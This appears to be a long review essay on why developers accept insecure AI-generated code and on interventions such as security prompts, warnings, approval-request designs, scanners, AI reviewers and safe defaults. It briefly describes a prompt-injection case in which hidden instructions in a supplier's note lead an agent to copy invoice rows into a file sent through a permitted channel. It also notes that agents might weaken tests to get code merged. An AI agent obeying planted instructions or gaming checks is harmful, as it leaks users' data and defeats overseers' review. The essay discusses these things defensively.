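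A simple calculation shows how a developer can know the risk, care about it and still have a reason to skip the review. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that a change has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw, that a careful review has a 40% chance of finding it, and that the flaw would cost the company $10,000. The average value of the review is then

0.02 × 0.40 × $10,000 = $80.

Suppose a review prevents $80 in losses and takes $50 worth of time, so the company comes out $30 ahead. If the developer bears only a tenth of the loss, in blame and a ruined weekend, the review is worth $8 to her. If the time also comes out of her own deadline, she bears the full $50 and skips the review.

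Raising her awareness of the risk does little to change this. If a talk convinces her that the chance of a flaw is 4% rather than 2%, the value of the review to her doubles to $16, which is still less than the $50 it costs her. She would have to believe that one change in eight contained a serious flaw before the review was worth doing. Her manager could change the result more easily by moving the deadline so that she no longer bears the $50 cost.

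The same calculation allows for other reasons why a developer might skip a careful review. A complacent developer underestimates the chance of a flaw. An overconfident one thinks a glance would find it 35% of the time, so a careful review adds only five percentage points, worth $10 even to the company. Sometimes skipping the review is the right decision. If a change to the colour of a button has a 0.1% chance of containing such a flaw, a careful review is worth $4, and the company should want the developer to spend the time elsewhere.

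Few developers work out anything like this, and many check code because they take pride in it or don't want customers to be harmed. The calculation also assumes that each person's share of responsibility is fixed, when often nobody has settled how it is divided. LeadDev's respondents disagreed about whether the person who requests an agent's change or the one who approves it is accountable, so each may reasonably hope that the other will be blamed. Some practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' sample claim that reviews improve when a team doesn't accept "the AI did it" as an excuse, but the researchers collected opinions and did not measure the effect.

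Pressure from colleagues may work the same way as pressure from managers. Agent users who felt they had to keep up with others were somewhat more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand (correlation of 0.21). One told Wu, Wermke and colleagues that agents added more work than they saved, but "we are very pressured to use it".

### Careless approval may come first

All these explanations assume that developers first become aware of the risk and then fail to check closely. But the order could be reversed for the link between knowing of incidents and approving actions without close review. A developer who approves an agent's requests without looking closely is more likely to have it leak a password, and she then knows of an incident because of how she works.

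Heavy use could also produce both awareness of the risk and frequent skimming. Suppose every developer skims the code from one request in ten. Someone who makes five requests a day skims once every two days, while someone who makes a hundred skims ten times a day and is much more likely to say in a survey that she does it "often". She has also had more chances to see something go wrong. The developer who knows more about incidents therefore appears more careless, even though both are equally careful.

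Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, but the survey didn't count requests, and two daily users may differ twentyfold in how many they see. The researchers also tried leaving out the 12 respondents who chose the same answer all the way down the list on the question about approvals, which made no difference.

A third possibility is that awareness leads developers to protect themselves in other ways. A developer who has seen an agent delete files might give it a copy of the project to work on and then approve commands freely, because it can do little damage there. Or, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest, she might watch the output and interrupt when necessary. The lack of a link between concern and safeguards counts against the idea that aware developers rely on measures like working on a copy, but being concerned is not the same as knowing of an incident. The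 survey is good evidence that awareness and careful approval don't reliably go together, but weak evidence that awareness makes anyone careless.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing one condition at a time and counting how many planted vulnerabilities developers find. To test awareness itself, half the participants would first read accounts of real incidents. The table lists a change to test each of the other explanations.

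| Explanation | What the researchers change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary goal | Make security an explicit part of the task for half the developers | They find more of the flaws they already know how to recognise |
| Complacency | Let half see the tool make frequent, obvious mistakes beforehand | They find more flaws, especially when they have a second task to do |
| Overconfidence | Show half their own results on a practice set of flaws | Those who did worse than they expected check more closely afterwards |
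| Habituation | Vary the number of harmless requests before a dangerous one | Refusals fall as the number rises and recover after a day's rest |
| Volume | Give half twice as long for the same number of changes | They find more flaws |
| Incentives | Pay half for each real flaw they find | They find more flaws without any new information about the risk |

Assigning each condition to participants by a separate coin toss would let the researchers use every participant in every comparison. About 200 developers would then be enough to detect a fairly large effect of any one condition. It may be more useful to test whether one condition's effect depends on another, for instance whether reading about incidents helps only people who also have extra time. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take about four times as many developers.

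The researchers would also need to know why someone missed a flaw. A second attempt after an explicit warning would help to show this. More time or money should help reviewers who could have found the flaw but didn't look for it. It would help much less with people like the 60 reviewers who looked again and still saw nothing wrong.

An experiment of a few hours can't show whether awareness of incidents or approval habits came first among the surveyed agent users, but researchers could investigate this by following developers from their first week with an agent. They would record how many requests each developer receives and refuses, and ask every month which incidents the developer has heard of. If awareness makes people more careful, developers should refuse more risky requests after learning of an incident. If careless approval leads to incidents, developers who learn of one through their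 own agent's mistakes should already have been refusing fewer requests before it happened.

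## Security instructions and training

If developers overlook security because it isn't part of the task, asking for it may help. Experiments on password storage have tested how much difference asking makes, first without AI tools and later with them. Developers should protect stored passwords even if the client doesn't mention it, so the task shows what they do when nobody asks.

### Password storage without AI

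In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to program the registration page of a social network. They told ten to store passwords securely and told the other ten that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. Seven of the ten who were told to store passwords securely protected them in some way, and four of those seven met the professional standard of the time. None of the other ten protected the passwords.

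The researchers scored each program from 0 to 7. A program earns one point each for:

- hashing the password
- adding a salt
- producing a hash of at least 160 bits
- repeating the calculation often enough to slow an attacker down
- choosing the salt at random
- using a salt of at least 32 bits
- using a function, such as Argon2, that also takes up a lot of memory

Six points met the professional standard. Unsalted MD5 earns one point, and unsalted SHA-256 earns two.

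Some students who left out security knew how to add it. In a pilot, several who had not received the security instruction finished the task, then went back to add secure storage after seeing questions about password security in the closing questionnaire.

*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) enlarged the sample to 40 students. Of the 20 who were given the security instruction, 12 gave the passwords some protection, compared with none of the 20 who weren't, although two of them tried. Eight of the students without the instruction hadn't known that hashing and salting were important, and three said that working code mattered more to them.

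Many of the students said they would have protected the passwords for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had lost its programmer and hired 43 freelancers (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). They left one out of the analysis because he suspected a study. Of the 21 freelancers who received the security instruction, 13 hashed the passwords in their first submission, compared with four of the 21 who didn't. The odds ratio was 6.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.44 to 37.04, so the instruction clearly helped, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

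Hashing of any kind is a low bar, however. This is how the 21 freelancers with the instruction first stored the passwords:

| Storage method | Freelancers |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 3 |
| Base64 or reversible encryption | 5 |
| Unsalted MD5 | 5 |
| Other hashing, 3 to 5 points | 3 |
| Hashing worth 6 points | 5 |

Base64 represents data in ordinary characters, and anyone can decode it without a key. One freelancer who used it said that "the clear password is not visible". The instruction led 18 of the 21 freelancers to do something about security, but only five of them did it well.

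The researchers asked 18 freelancers for secure storage after their first submissions stored passwords in plain text. Twelve then hashed the passwords, and four reached 6 points. One freelancer called the job "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes, while another asked for an extra €20.

Afterwards, 30 freelancers said that they store passwords securely even when nobody asks. Fourteen of them had sent in an insecure program first.

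### The same task with AI assistants

In *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the task with 21 students in 2023 and 80 freelancers in 2024. They randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions: no instruction, an instruction to use an AI tool of their choice, an instruction to store passwords securely, or both instructions. Everyone was free to use AI, and most of those who did chose ChatGPT.

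The student study was too small for statistical comparisons, and only eight of the 21 students got the registration page to work. The average scores were 0 with no instruction, 2.4 with the AI instruction, 0.3 with the security instruction and 3.7 with both. The security instruction group scored low mostly because the task was difficult, since five of its six students never produced a working page.

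In the screen recordings, one student who had only the AI instruction asked ChatGPT about validating passwords and received an answer that also mentioned bcrypt. The student adopted every suggestion except bcrypt. Another student, who had both instructions, received a sound bcrypt example but had trouble importing the library and told ChatGPT that adding libraries wasn't possible. ChatGPT then supplied unsalted SHA-256, which the student submitted.

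In interviews after the task, 14 of the 21 students said they didn't trust AI advice on security, citing outdated information, data protection and flaws in the suggestions. Eleven of the 14 had nevertheless used an assistant. Only two of the 21 students had checked every snippet before adopting it, and neither was among the 14. One of the distrustful students copied code without evaluating it. This is unusually direct evidence that distrust need not lead to checking, because the researchers recorded both in the same people on the same day. The sample is too small to show that distrust makes anyone careless.

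The freelancer study had enough participants to compare the groups. When a first submission left the passwords readable, the researchers asked again for secure storage. The table gives average scores before and after that request, excluding two programs that didn't work.

| Instruction | First submission | Final submission | First submissions with 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 5.2 | 4 of 19 |
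| Use AI | 0.3 | 3.4 | 0 of 19 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 4.6 | 10 of 20 |
| Both | 3.3 | 3.9 | 9 of 20 |

On first submissions, both groups with the security instruction scored significantly higher than both groups without it (p-values from 0.00009 to 0.048 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect size for the security instruction alone, compared with no instruction, was 0.53. In a random pair of freelancers, one from each group, the chance that the one with the instruction scored higher was 53 percentage points greater than the chance that the other did.

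The AI instruction made no significant difference, whether or not people also had the security instruction. Yardim and colleagues conclude that it did not weaken the security instruction. That is a little too confident, because a moderate effect can easily go undetected in groups of 20, and in both comparisons the group with the AI instruction scored lower. Telling developers to use AI is not enough by itself to make their code secure, since 17 of the 19 people given only that instruction left the passwords readable.

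The request after the first submission also worked well. Of the 41 freelancers who received it, 35 sent a new version and 19 reached 6 points. The group that started with no instruction ended with the highest average, 5.2. Yardim and colleagues compare this with "initial" scores of 4.6 and 3.9 for the two groups with the security instruction. Their table lists those as final scores, with initial scores of 4.0 and 3.3. Asking for security once the page works may therefore be at least as effective as asking at the start, possibly because the developer then has only one thing to think about. However, the researchers didn't test this difference, and the people who received the request also got a second attempt.

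Six freelancers declined to change their programs. Most thought Base64 had already protected the passwords, and one thought the database had encrypted them. Repeating an instruction is unlikely to help someone who believes they have already followed it.

### Whether the AI helped

Among freelancers given both instructions, the 13 who used AI averaged 4.6 points on their first submission, and the seven who didn't averaged 0.9 (p = 0.014). Yardim and colleagues take this as evidence that AI improves security when developers also receive guidance. But the freelancers chose whether to use AI, and those seven had disregarded an explicit instruction to use it. They may have read the whole task carelessly, including the line about passwords. In the group given only the security instruction, where freelancers could work without AI and still follow the task, the averages were much closer, at 4.2 with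 AI and 3.7 without.

The researchers also attribute an improvement since 2019 to AI. Freelancers with the security instruction averaged about 2.2 points on their first submission in 2019 and 4.0 in 2024. But those who worked without AI in 2024 averaged 3.7, so most of the improvement probably has another cause. The two studies recruited from different websites, and the freelancers in 2024 knew they were taking part in research.

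### Giving the instruction to the tool

A developer can also ask the AI to make the code secure. When Mousavi and colleagues added a general request for security to finished Copilot chats, Copilot fixed some flaws and missed others. In newer experiments, the first prompt includes security requirements, and an agent builds a whole application.

Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had Claude Opus 4.8 build six web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with general security requirements added. Scanners and manual tests confirmed 51 weaknesses in the plain versions and 24 in the versions with security requirements. All 13 weaknesses rated high or critical were in the plain versions, and three of those versions stored passwords in plain text. Each version was generated only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

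Andročec's *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes a much larger experiment. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each built applications from 100 descriptions, once with an added paragraph and once without it, for a total of 400 applications. The paragraph called for measures such as hashing passwords with bcrypt or Argon2, guarding against SQL injection, and restricting users to their own resources. Andročec then ran the same scanners on every application.

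| | Without paragraph | With paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Findings per application, Codex | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code, total | 103 | 54 |
| Packages per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Packages per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| High-severity warnings about packages, total | 198 | 344 |

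The paragraph reduced findings by about 35% (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%), with no clear difference between the tools. It also roughly doubled the number of packages each application used, which led to more warnings about known vulnerabilities in those packages. The number of high-severity warnings per package didn't rise.

Some of the extra packages were unnecessary, and the agents seem to have treated some of the requirements as features to build. In 38 comparable pairs of applications whose descriptions didn't mention users or accounts, 36 of the versions with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 of the versions without the paragraph.

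All the high-severity warnings about newly added packages traced back to three packages. One was bcrypt, which provides the function that the paragraph recommended. Its warnings came from other software that it brings in to install itself, not from the password hashing. Twelve applications used only alternatives without that software, such as bcryptjs, and had no high-severity package warnings, while the other 67 averaged 5.1 each. Andročec suggests naming the packages in the prompt. This is sensible but untested, because the agents chose the packages themselves and Andročec noticed the pattern only afterwards.

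The drop of a third in findings does not show that risk fell by as much, because Andročec did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of them, and most of the reduction was in issues such as missing security headers and cookie settings. The paragraph included the rule that the shop's profile endpoint lacks, but scanners are poor at testing that rule. The smaller study gives better evidence on this because Andročec tested access control by hand, and missing access control was among the weaknesses that the added requirements reduced. This result is encouraging, but it comes from six pairs of applications.

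Security instructions may also help less in an existing project. Andročec cites SusVibes, a benchmark in which agents add features to real open-source software. The strongest agent's solutions were secure in 11.8% of tasks, and hints about the vulnerability didn't solve the problem. A prompt for a new application can determine all of its settings, but an agent working on an existing one has to discover rules that other people made, such as who may edit which profile. Some earlier studies of prompts for short pieces of code found large improvements, while others found no significant reduction in vulnerabilities.

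None of these experiments compared instructing the developer to write secure code with instructing the tool to do so on the same task. The two approaches probably complement each other. A developer who wants secure code still has to ask for it in the prompt, and small differences in wording can matter. Two students in Yardim and colleagues' study asked ChatGPT for secure password storage in similar words, and one received PBKDF2, an older slow function, while the other received bcrypt.

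### Teaching that risks exist and teaching how to find a flaw

An instruction can only draw on knowledge the developer or the tool already has. A course could add to the developer's knowledge, but its effect probably depends on what it teaches. For the profile endpoint, a lesson about risk would warn developers that AI tools often get access control wrong. A lesson about finding the flaw would teach them to look, wherever a request contains an ID, for the line that compares it with the logged-in user, and to try changing another customer's record if that line is missing.

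The case for more lessons about risk is weak. Most of the students in Yardim and colleagues' study already distrusted AI on security, so a lecture on the dangers of AI code would have repeated what they already believed. Yet few of the students checked the AI's code consistently.

Specific lessons seem more likely to help, because developers in the experiments repeatedly made specific mistakes. The 80 freelancers rated their knowledge of secure password storage at 5.3 out of 7 on average, yet about half had misconceptions about it. Some confused hashing with encryption, and a few used the username as a salt. A developer who thinks that Base64 protects a password needs to see an encoded password decoded. A client could also avoid the problem by asking for bcrypt instead of "secure" storage, but none of the password experiments compared a vague instruction with a precise one.

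### Courses

The password experiments provide only indirect evidence on whether security courses help. In the 2018 study, students had taken between zero and four security classes, and Naiakshina and colleagues found no significant link between classes and secure code. The odds ratio was 1.39, with a confidence interval from 0.29 to 7.02, so the data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or harm. Jost and colleagues found no advantage for developers with previous security experience, but they counted a single course as experience.

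Individual cases from the 2017 study show why knowledge and secure code may be so loosely connected. Two students rated their security expertise highest, at 23 out of 28. The one who received the security instruction scored 5.5, while the one who didn't left the passwords unprotected. The student with the lowest self-rating, 8, had the instruction and a framework with built-in password hashing, and scored 6, although the registration page didn't work.

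None of these studies assigned people to a course at random. Students who choose security classes may have been more careful to begin with, which would make the classes look more effective than they are. To measure the effect of a course, researchers would have to teach a random half of a group, give everyone an ordinary programming task that doesn't mention security, and give everyone a different task of the same kind some months later. Without the later task, they couldn't tell whether the course had taught a lasting skill or the recent lesson had only reminded people to think about security.

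### Checklists

Yardim and colleagues recommend short checklists and review procedures for AI-written code, but they did not test them. In the closest controlled study, by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, reviewers of ordinary code detected vulnerabilities far more often when asked to focus on security. Some of these reviewers also received a security checklist, but it did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in the code change.

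Checklists can still be useful. The reviewers had only one change to read and had just heard that security mattered, so they had little need of a reminder. A checklist might help more when someone is tired after reviewing many pull requests, though people could also start ticking the items without reading them. It is harder to answer a question such as "Which line stops one customer from editing another's profile?" without looking at the code than to tick an item such as "access control checked".

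### Exercises with planted flaws

In a seeded-flaw exercise, an instructor plants vulnerabilities in AI-written code, asks developers to review it, and then shows them what they missed. The format is promising because developers seldom get this feedback in their daily work. It can also correct overconfidence, since developers who have just approved vulnerable code can't easily go on believing that only other people make that mistake.

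There is little evidence for such exercises. The 2018 password study happened to work a little like one, because half the students learned only at the end that it was about security. Naiakshina and colleagues report that most participants said they had learned a lot from the deception and would be more aware of security in future, even when not asked to be. But the students said this minutes after the surprise, and the study did not follow up with them. In the survey by Ryan and colleagues, some developers dropped their improved practices within months of a real breach, so good intentions after a study could fade at least as quickly.

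A fair test would give new code to developers who had done the exercise and to others who had spent the same time hearing about real incidents. The code should include flaws of the kinds practised in the exercise and flaws of other kinds. If the developers who did the exercise do better only on the kinds they practised, it has taught them to find those particular flaws. If they do better on both, it may also have made them more careful, or just quicker to reject code.

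### The habit of asking for security

Andročec's results show that one paragraph about security in the prompt can change what an agent builds, which is a reason to train developers to write such paragraphs. But Andročec supplied the paragraph every time, so the experiments don't show whether trained developers would still be writing one a month later. Most of the developers whom Bappy and colleagues watched didn't ask for security even right after an interview about it, so a new habit would probably need a lot of support.

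A team can rely less on developers' memory by saving the paragraph of security instructions in a prompt template or the agent's configuration file, as Andročec recommends. Someone still has to adapt it to each project. Otherwise, the agent may add a login system to a page that has no user accounts, and the instructions will still not specify which customers and staff may edit which profiles, the one rule a general paragraph can't supply.

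## Warnings, safe defaults and other changes to the tools

A security instruction helps only if someone remembers to give it. Tool makers can build in a reminder or design the tool so that developers don't need one. These designs differ mainly in how much the developer still has to do. A warning helps developers who read it, believe it and know what to do instead, while a tool that hashes passwords properly by default also helps those who have never heard of hashing.

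### Warnings about insecure suggestions

A coding assistant, or a scanner running beside it, can mark a suggestion as insecure before the developer accepts it. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, tested this with 76 freelancers, who each did a password storage task in one of four conditions. In three of them, the freelancers had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5. Warnings made people more aware of security, as did security prompts and official password guidelines. But 32% of those who received a warning still accepted weak code because they mistakenly thought it was secure, and many of them were confident that it was.

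Few people saw the warning. If the conditions were equal in size and only one included the warning, 19 people saw it, and 32% is six of them. The true share could then plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 54%. The 32% also doesn't show how much the warning helped, which depends on how many people would have accepted MD5 without it.

Warnings probably work less well in daily use than in an experiment with a single task. The students in Vance and colleagues' phone study refused fewer and fewer dangerous apps over three weeks, although they knew the rule. To counter this, tool makers can warn rarely and give a concrete reason, for example that a thief can try billions of guesses a second against an MD5 hash. Such a reason might also persuade some of the people who thought MD5 was safe.

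A more basic objection to warnings is that a tool that can recognise MD5 in a login page could usually write bcrypt instead. Warnings make more sense when the tool can't tell what the developer needs. For example, a program may use MD5 to detect accidental damage to a file, where MD5's speed is useful and no attacker is involved.

### Advice that the model volunteers

Chat assistants sometimes bring up security without being asked. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, searched 3,794 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared publicly by October 2023 and found 102 technical ones that discussed security. ChatGPT raised the subject first in 69 of them. Of those 69, users followed up on it in 14, continued without mentioning it in 49, and ended the conversation in six.

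Some of the 49 may have used the advice without saying so. Much of the advice was also too general to act on, such as a reminder to keep privacy and security in mind. More specific advice could lead to a change in the code. After ChatGPT recommended prepared statements, which keep input separate from the database command, one user asked it to rewrite the code to use them.

Sajadi and colleagues tested how reliably models give such advice without being asked. They gave three models from 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3) 300 programming questions from Stack Overflow. Each question contained vulnerable code but asked about something else. In one, a developer wanted to remove stray characters from a list of web addresses, and the code had certificate checking switched off. All three models fixed the stray characters, but none mentioned the certificate checking.

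On average, the models warned about the flaw in 30% of the questions where Stack Overflow users had pointed it out. The average was 13.7% for questions where no user had pointed out the flaw and the researchers had rewritten the code so that the models were less likely to recognise it. If 68% of developers then acted on a warning, as the freelancers' results might suggest, about 9% of the flaws in this second group would get fixed.

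Newer models may well notice more security problems. But if an assistant ends every answer with a security reminder, developers will learn to skip it. Tying each warning to a line of code and a known problem would help. Sajadi and colleagues built a tool that does part of this by running CodeQL on the code in a question and adding its findings to the prompt. They report safer answers, although the model then depends on what CodeQL can find.

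### Showing where the code may be wrong

Other designs give developers information for judging the code themselves. For *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed, in the summer of 2022, 17 developers who used Copilot. One had spent half an hour finding an extra bracket in a long suggestion. The researchers then sketched several aids and showed them to 12 other developers. The aids included confidence scores, a dashboard showing how often a developer accepted suggestions, and a setting that would allow only suggestions that had passed a security check.

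The 12 developers thought the aids were promising, but Wang and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure whether the aids helped anyone judge code better. One developer said that seeing how much time Copilot saved would make them "more prone to depend on it". Time saved is not a measure of security, so a dashboard that shows it could increase reliance without helping developers judge when to trust the code.

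Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, measured the effect of highlighting uncertain code. They gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks with faulty answers from the 2022 version of Codex. Each programmer did one task without highlights and the other two with a different kind of highlight for each.

One kind marked the *tokens*, or small pieces of text, that Codex had given a low probability. These probabilities are easy to calculate, but a low one often means only that there were many good options, such as possible names for a function. The other kind marked the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. To find these, the researchers had nine other programmers correct the same answers and recorded what they edited.

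Highlighting by probability brought no benefit. Programmers took an average of 8.6 minutes with the highlights based on edits, 9.6 with the probability highlights and 9.3 with none. Only the difference between the two kinds of highlights was statistically significant. The programmers' code passed 50% of the tests with the edit highlights, 30% with the probability highlights and 38% with none, but these differences could be due to chance.

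Some programmers may also have relied too much on the highlights. On one task, changing only the highlighted tokens would produce code that passed all the tests but got a rare case wrong. Three of the nine people with edit highlights made this mistake, about the same share as in the other groups, but they submitted their code sooner.

The larger problem for security is that highlights mark existing code, while the flaw in the shop's profile endpoint is a missing line. A tool could highlight the whole function, but it would first have to detect that something was missing. The researchers' method also only works if people have already corrected the same code. They suggest that a tool could learn from records of programmers' edits, but those records would mostly contain the mistakes that programmers notice.

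A tool could also show several different answers. If one stores passwords with bcrypt and another with SHA-256, the developer has a reason to find out why they differ. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed participants designs that included alternative answers, but only to get their reactions. The method fails when all the answers share a flaw. Three versions of the endpoint that all lack an ownership check might even reassure the developer.

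### Reports that explain a flaw

After a scanner finds a flaw, the developer still has to understand the result. For a C function that returned the address of memory it was about to give up, CodeQL's message was "May return stack-allocated memory from pwd." *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports* (Mamede, Campos and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that turns such messages into structured reports. Each report describes what the flaw is, where it is, why it matters and how an attacker could use it, and includes a suggested fix. CodeQL finds the flaw, and GPT-4o writes the explanation and the fix.

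Mamede and colleagues tested the structured reports with 25 developers who had varying knowledge of security. The developers' fixes took 33% less time with these reports than with reports from CodeQL and Amazon Q, and more of the fixes were correct.

But scanners raise false alarms, and a clear explanation could make a false alarm more convincing. Kaufman and Murali found that even poor explanations raised programmers' confidence in their judgments. The tool automatically checks that each report contains the required parts, but not that they are true. The reports trace how data reaches the dangerous line, which gives a careful developer something to verify, but they can't help with flaws the scanner misses.

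### Approval requests that show the consequence

A developer supervising a coding agent often has less information than a reviewer reading a diff. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in current products show only the command, on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. In the same paper's analysis of 290 reports, ineffective user review contributed to the problem in 105. Users had switched to automatic approval in 80 of these and the requests were uninformative in 31, with some reports counted in both groups.

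Even a clear request can hide the danger if it shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user allows it to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy full invoice rows into "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

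The researchers tested four kinds of request on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Two of the kinds contained the same facts, but one listed them chronologically and the other summarized what the action would do, with links to the supporting events.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
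|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary did 7.9 percentage points better than the log after adjustment, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The summary didn't help with dangers that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design.

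For the agent's request to upload the shop's mail settings, the summary might state that the file contains the database password and that the command would make it public. Few developers would approve that. But someone who gets 50 requests a day would spend about 14 more minutes on them with the summary than with the short description, and would refuse about three more harmless ones. In the experiment, half the requests were unsafe, which keeps people alert. In ordinary use, a developer may see hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one, and could stop reading the summaries just as people stop reading commands.

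Tools can ask for permission less often by screening actions automatically and asking only about the risky ones. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security* described this as an academic idea that no product had adopted. By August, Anthropic had made an automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, proposes that requests show whether an action can be undone and require extra confirmation when it can't.

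### Scanning before the merge

Automatic scanning requires less of developers because no one has to decide to run it. A team can set up its project to block a pull request from merging until the scanner finds no serious problems. *The VibeSec Reckoning*, an article on the software designer Martin Fowler's website, contrasts this enforced check with security rules in the prompt, which it calls "a suggestion."

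A gate stops only the flaws its scanner can detect. Blain and Noiseux tested scanners on flaws they had proved, mostly arithmetic errors, and the scanners missed nearly all of them. Scanners would usually fail to detect a missing ownership check too.

Teams can add their own tests to the gate. The shop's team, for example, could add the security test that tries to change another customer's record. Someone has to think of the test first, but it would then run on every later change, including those made by agents, without anyone having to remember it. The team would also need to prevent agents from deleting or weakening the test to get their own code through.

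False alarms are the main drawback. If a gate often blocks harmless changes, developers look for ways around it and may start dismissing its warnings without reading them. A team can begin by blocking only the few kinds of flaw the scanner identifies reliably, such as MD5 in password storage, and showing other findings as comments.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers read a change and comment on it much as a colleague would. They can consider the purpose of the code, which most scanners can't, and they don't get tired. Early results were poor. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested a preview of Copilot's review feature in early 2025 on seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code. The feature produced fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly about spelling and style. In WebGoat, an application built to teach about vulnerabilities, it reviewed 1,011 files and left one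 comment, about a typo.

Pull requests with a thousand files are unusual, but the feature also missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting in short test programs. Its results also varied between two reviews of one project, from no comments on the first to seven on the second, some of them relevant to security. The test shows that in early 2025 an AI reviewer's lack of comments could be worthless as evidence that code was secure, but it is a poor guide to what current models can find.

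A later test by Blain and Noiseux had more encouraging results. They asked five models to review the security of programs that each had written itself, all of which contained a proven flaw. The models identified 70 of the 89 programs as vulnerable (78.7%), with rates ranging from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large. Models can evidently recognise many flaws that they don't avoid when writing code, which is a good reason to have them review it as a separate step.

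But every program in Blain and Noiseux's test was flawed, so a model that labelled all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. The test couldn't measure false alarms, which matter at least as much as the share of flaws caught. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious flaw and an AI reviewer catches 78.7% of them, or about 16. If it also flags 10% of the other 980 changes, developers see 98 false alarms, and only about one alarm in seven is real. If it flags 1% of them, developers see about 10 false alarms, and most alarms are real. Both reviewers would have got the same score in the test, but developers would probably soon start ignoring the one with more false alarms.

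Newer evidence on AI review in practice is mixed. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a pilot in which a model from a different company reviewed a coding agent's finished work and returned advice without changing the code. The reviews found some important problems, but the pilot covered only 20 pairs of tasks. A model from another company may be less likely to miss the same problems as the first, though both may have been trained on much of the same public code. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study of 3,109 pull requests in which AI reviewers' comments contained a lot of noise. It also cites research in which using agents was sometimes associated with faster decisions but not with better reviews.

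### Whether reliance just moves to the reviewer

An AI reviewer could lead people to trust the review the same way they trusted the code. The harm depends on how well the tool finds each kind of flaw.

Suppose a human reviewer working alone finds 50% of flaws. Her team adds an AI reviewer that finds 60%, and she relaxes so much that she finds only 10% of the rest. Together they find 64%, so security improves even though she has become careless. But suppose the AI reviewer finds only 20% of missing access checks. If she again finds 10% of the rest, together they find 28%, down from the 50% she used to find alone. The team now catches more flaws overall, but a missing access check like the one in the profile endpoint is more likely to reach customers.

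A team can reduce this risk by giving people a specific job that the AI does badly, such as confirming who may change each record. The team can also let the AI comment on changes but not approve them. According to *Who Approved This?* (2026), Anthropic's internal review agents comment on nearly every pull request but do not approve any, while GitHub's reviewer agent can approve them. The paper examines a financial technology start-up where agents worked through employees' own accounts, so an approval under a person's name didn't prove that the person had looked at the change.

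### Safe defaults

A safe default makes the easiest choice a secure one. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, for example, a default Python setting protected most of the developers who worked without AI. The clearest test of a deliberately designed default is *Let's Hash* (Geierhaas, Ortloff and colleagues, 2022), a study of a website of the same name that offers ready-made code for passwords and logins. The researchers asked 179 freelancers to do three short tasks using the basic site, a version that guided them through the options, or their usual sources. The table shows the share whose code both worked and was secure.

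| Task | Basic site | Guided version | Usual sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store passwords | 93% | 82% | 33% |
| Enforce rules for choosing passwords | 91% | 75% | 36% |
| Generate one-time login codes | 86% | 79% | 16% |

These improvements are large, and all were statistically significant. The figures in the paper's summary are even higher, with users of the site "between 5 and 32 times as likely" to write secure code, but these are ratios of odds, not probabilities. For password storage, people with the basic site were about 2.8 times as likely to succeed as those with their usual sources. Part of the benefit came from more people getting their code to work at all. On that task, 97% did so with the basic site and 81% without it.

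The freelancers didn't have to become more careful or learn how hashing works, and they typically spent less than three minutes on the site. People with the guided version, which asked more questions about their needs, did slightly worse, though the difference could be due to chance. Most of the remaining errors came from people who hadn't used the supplied code.

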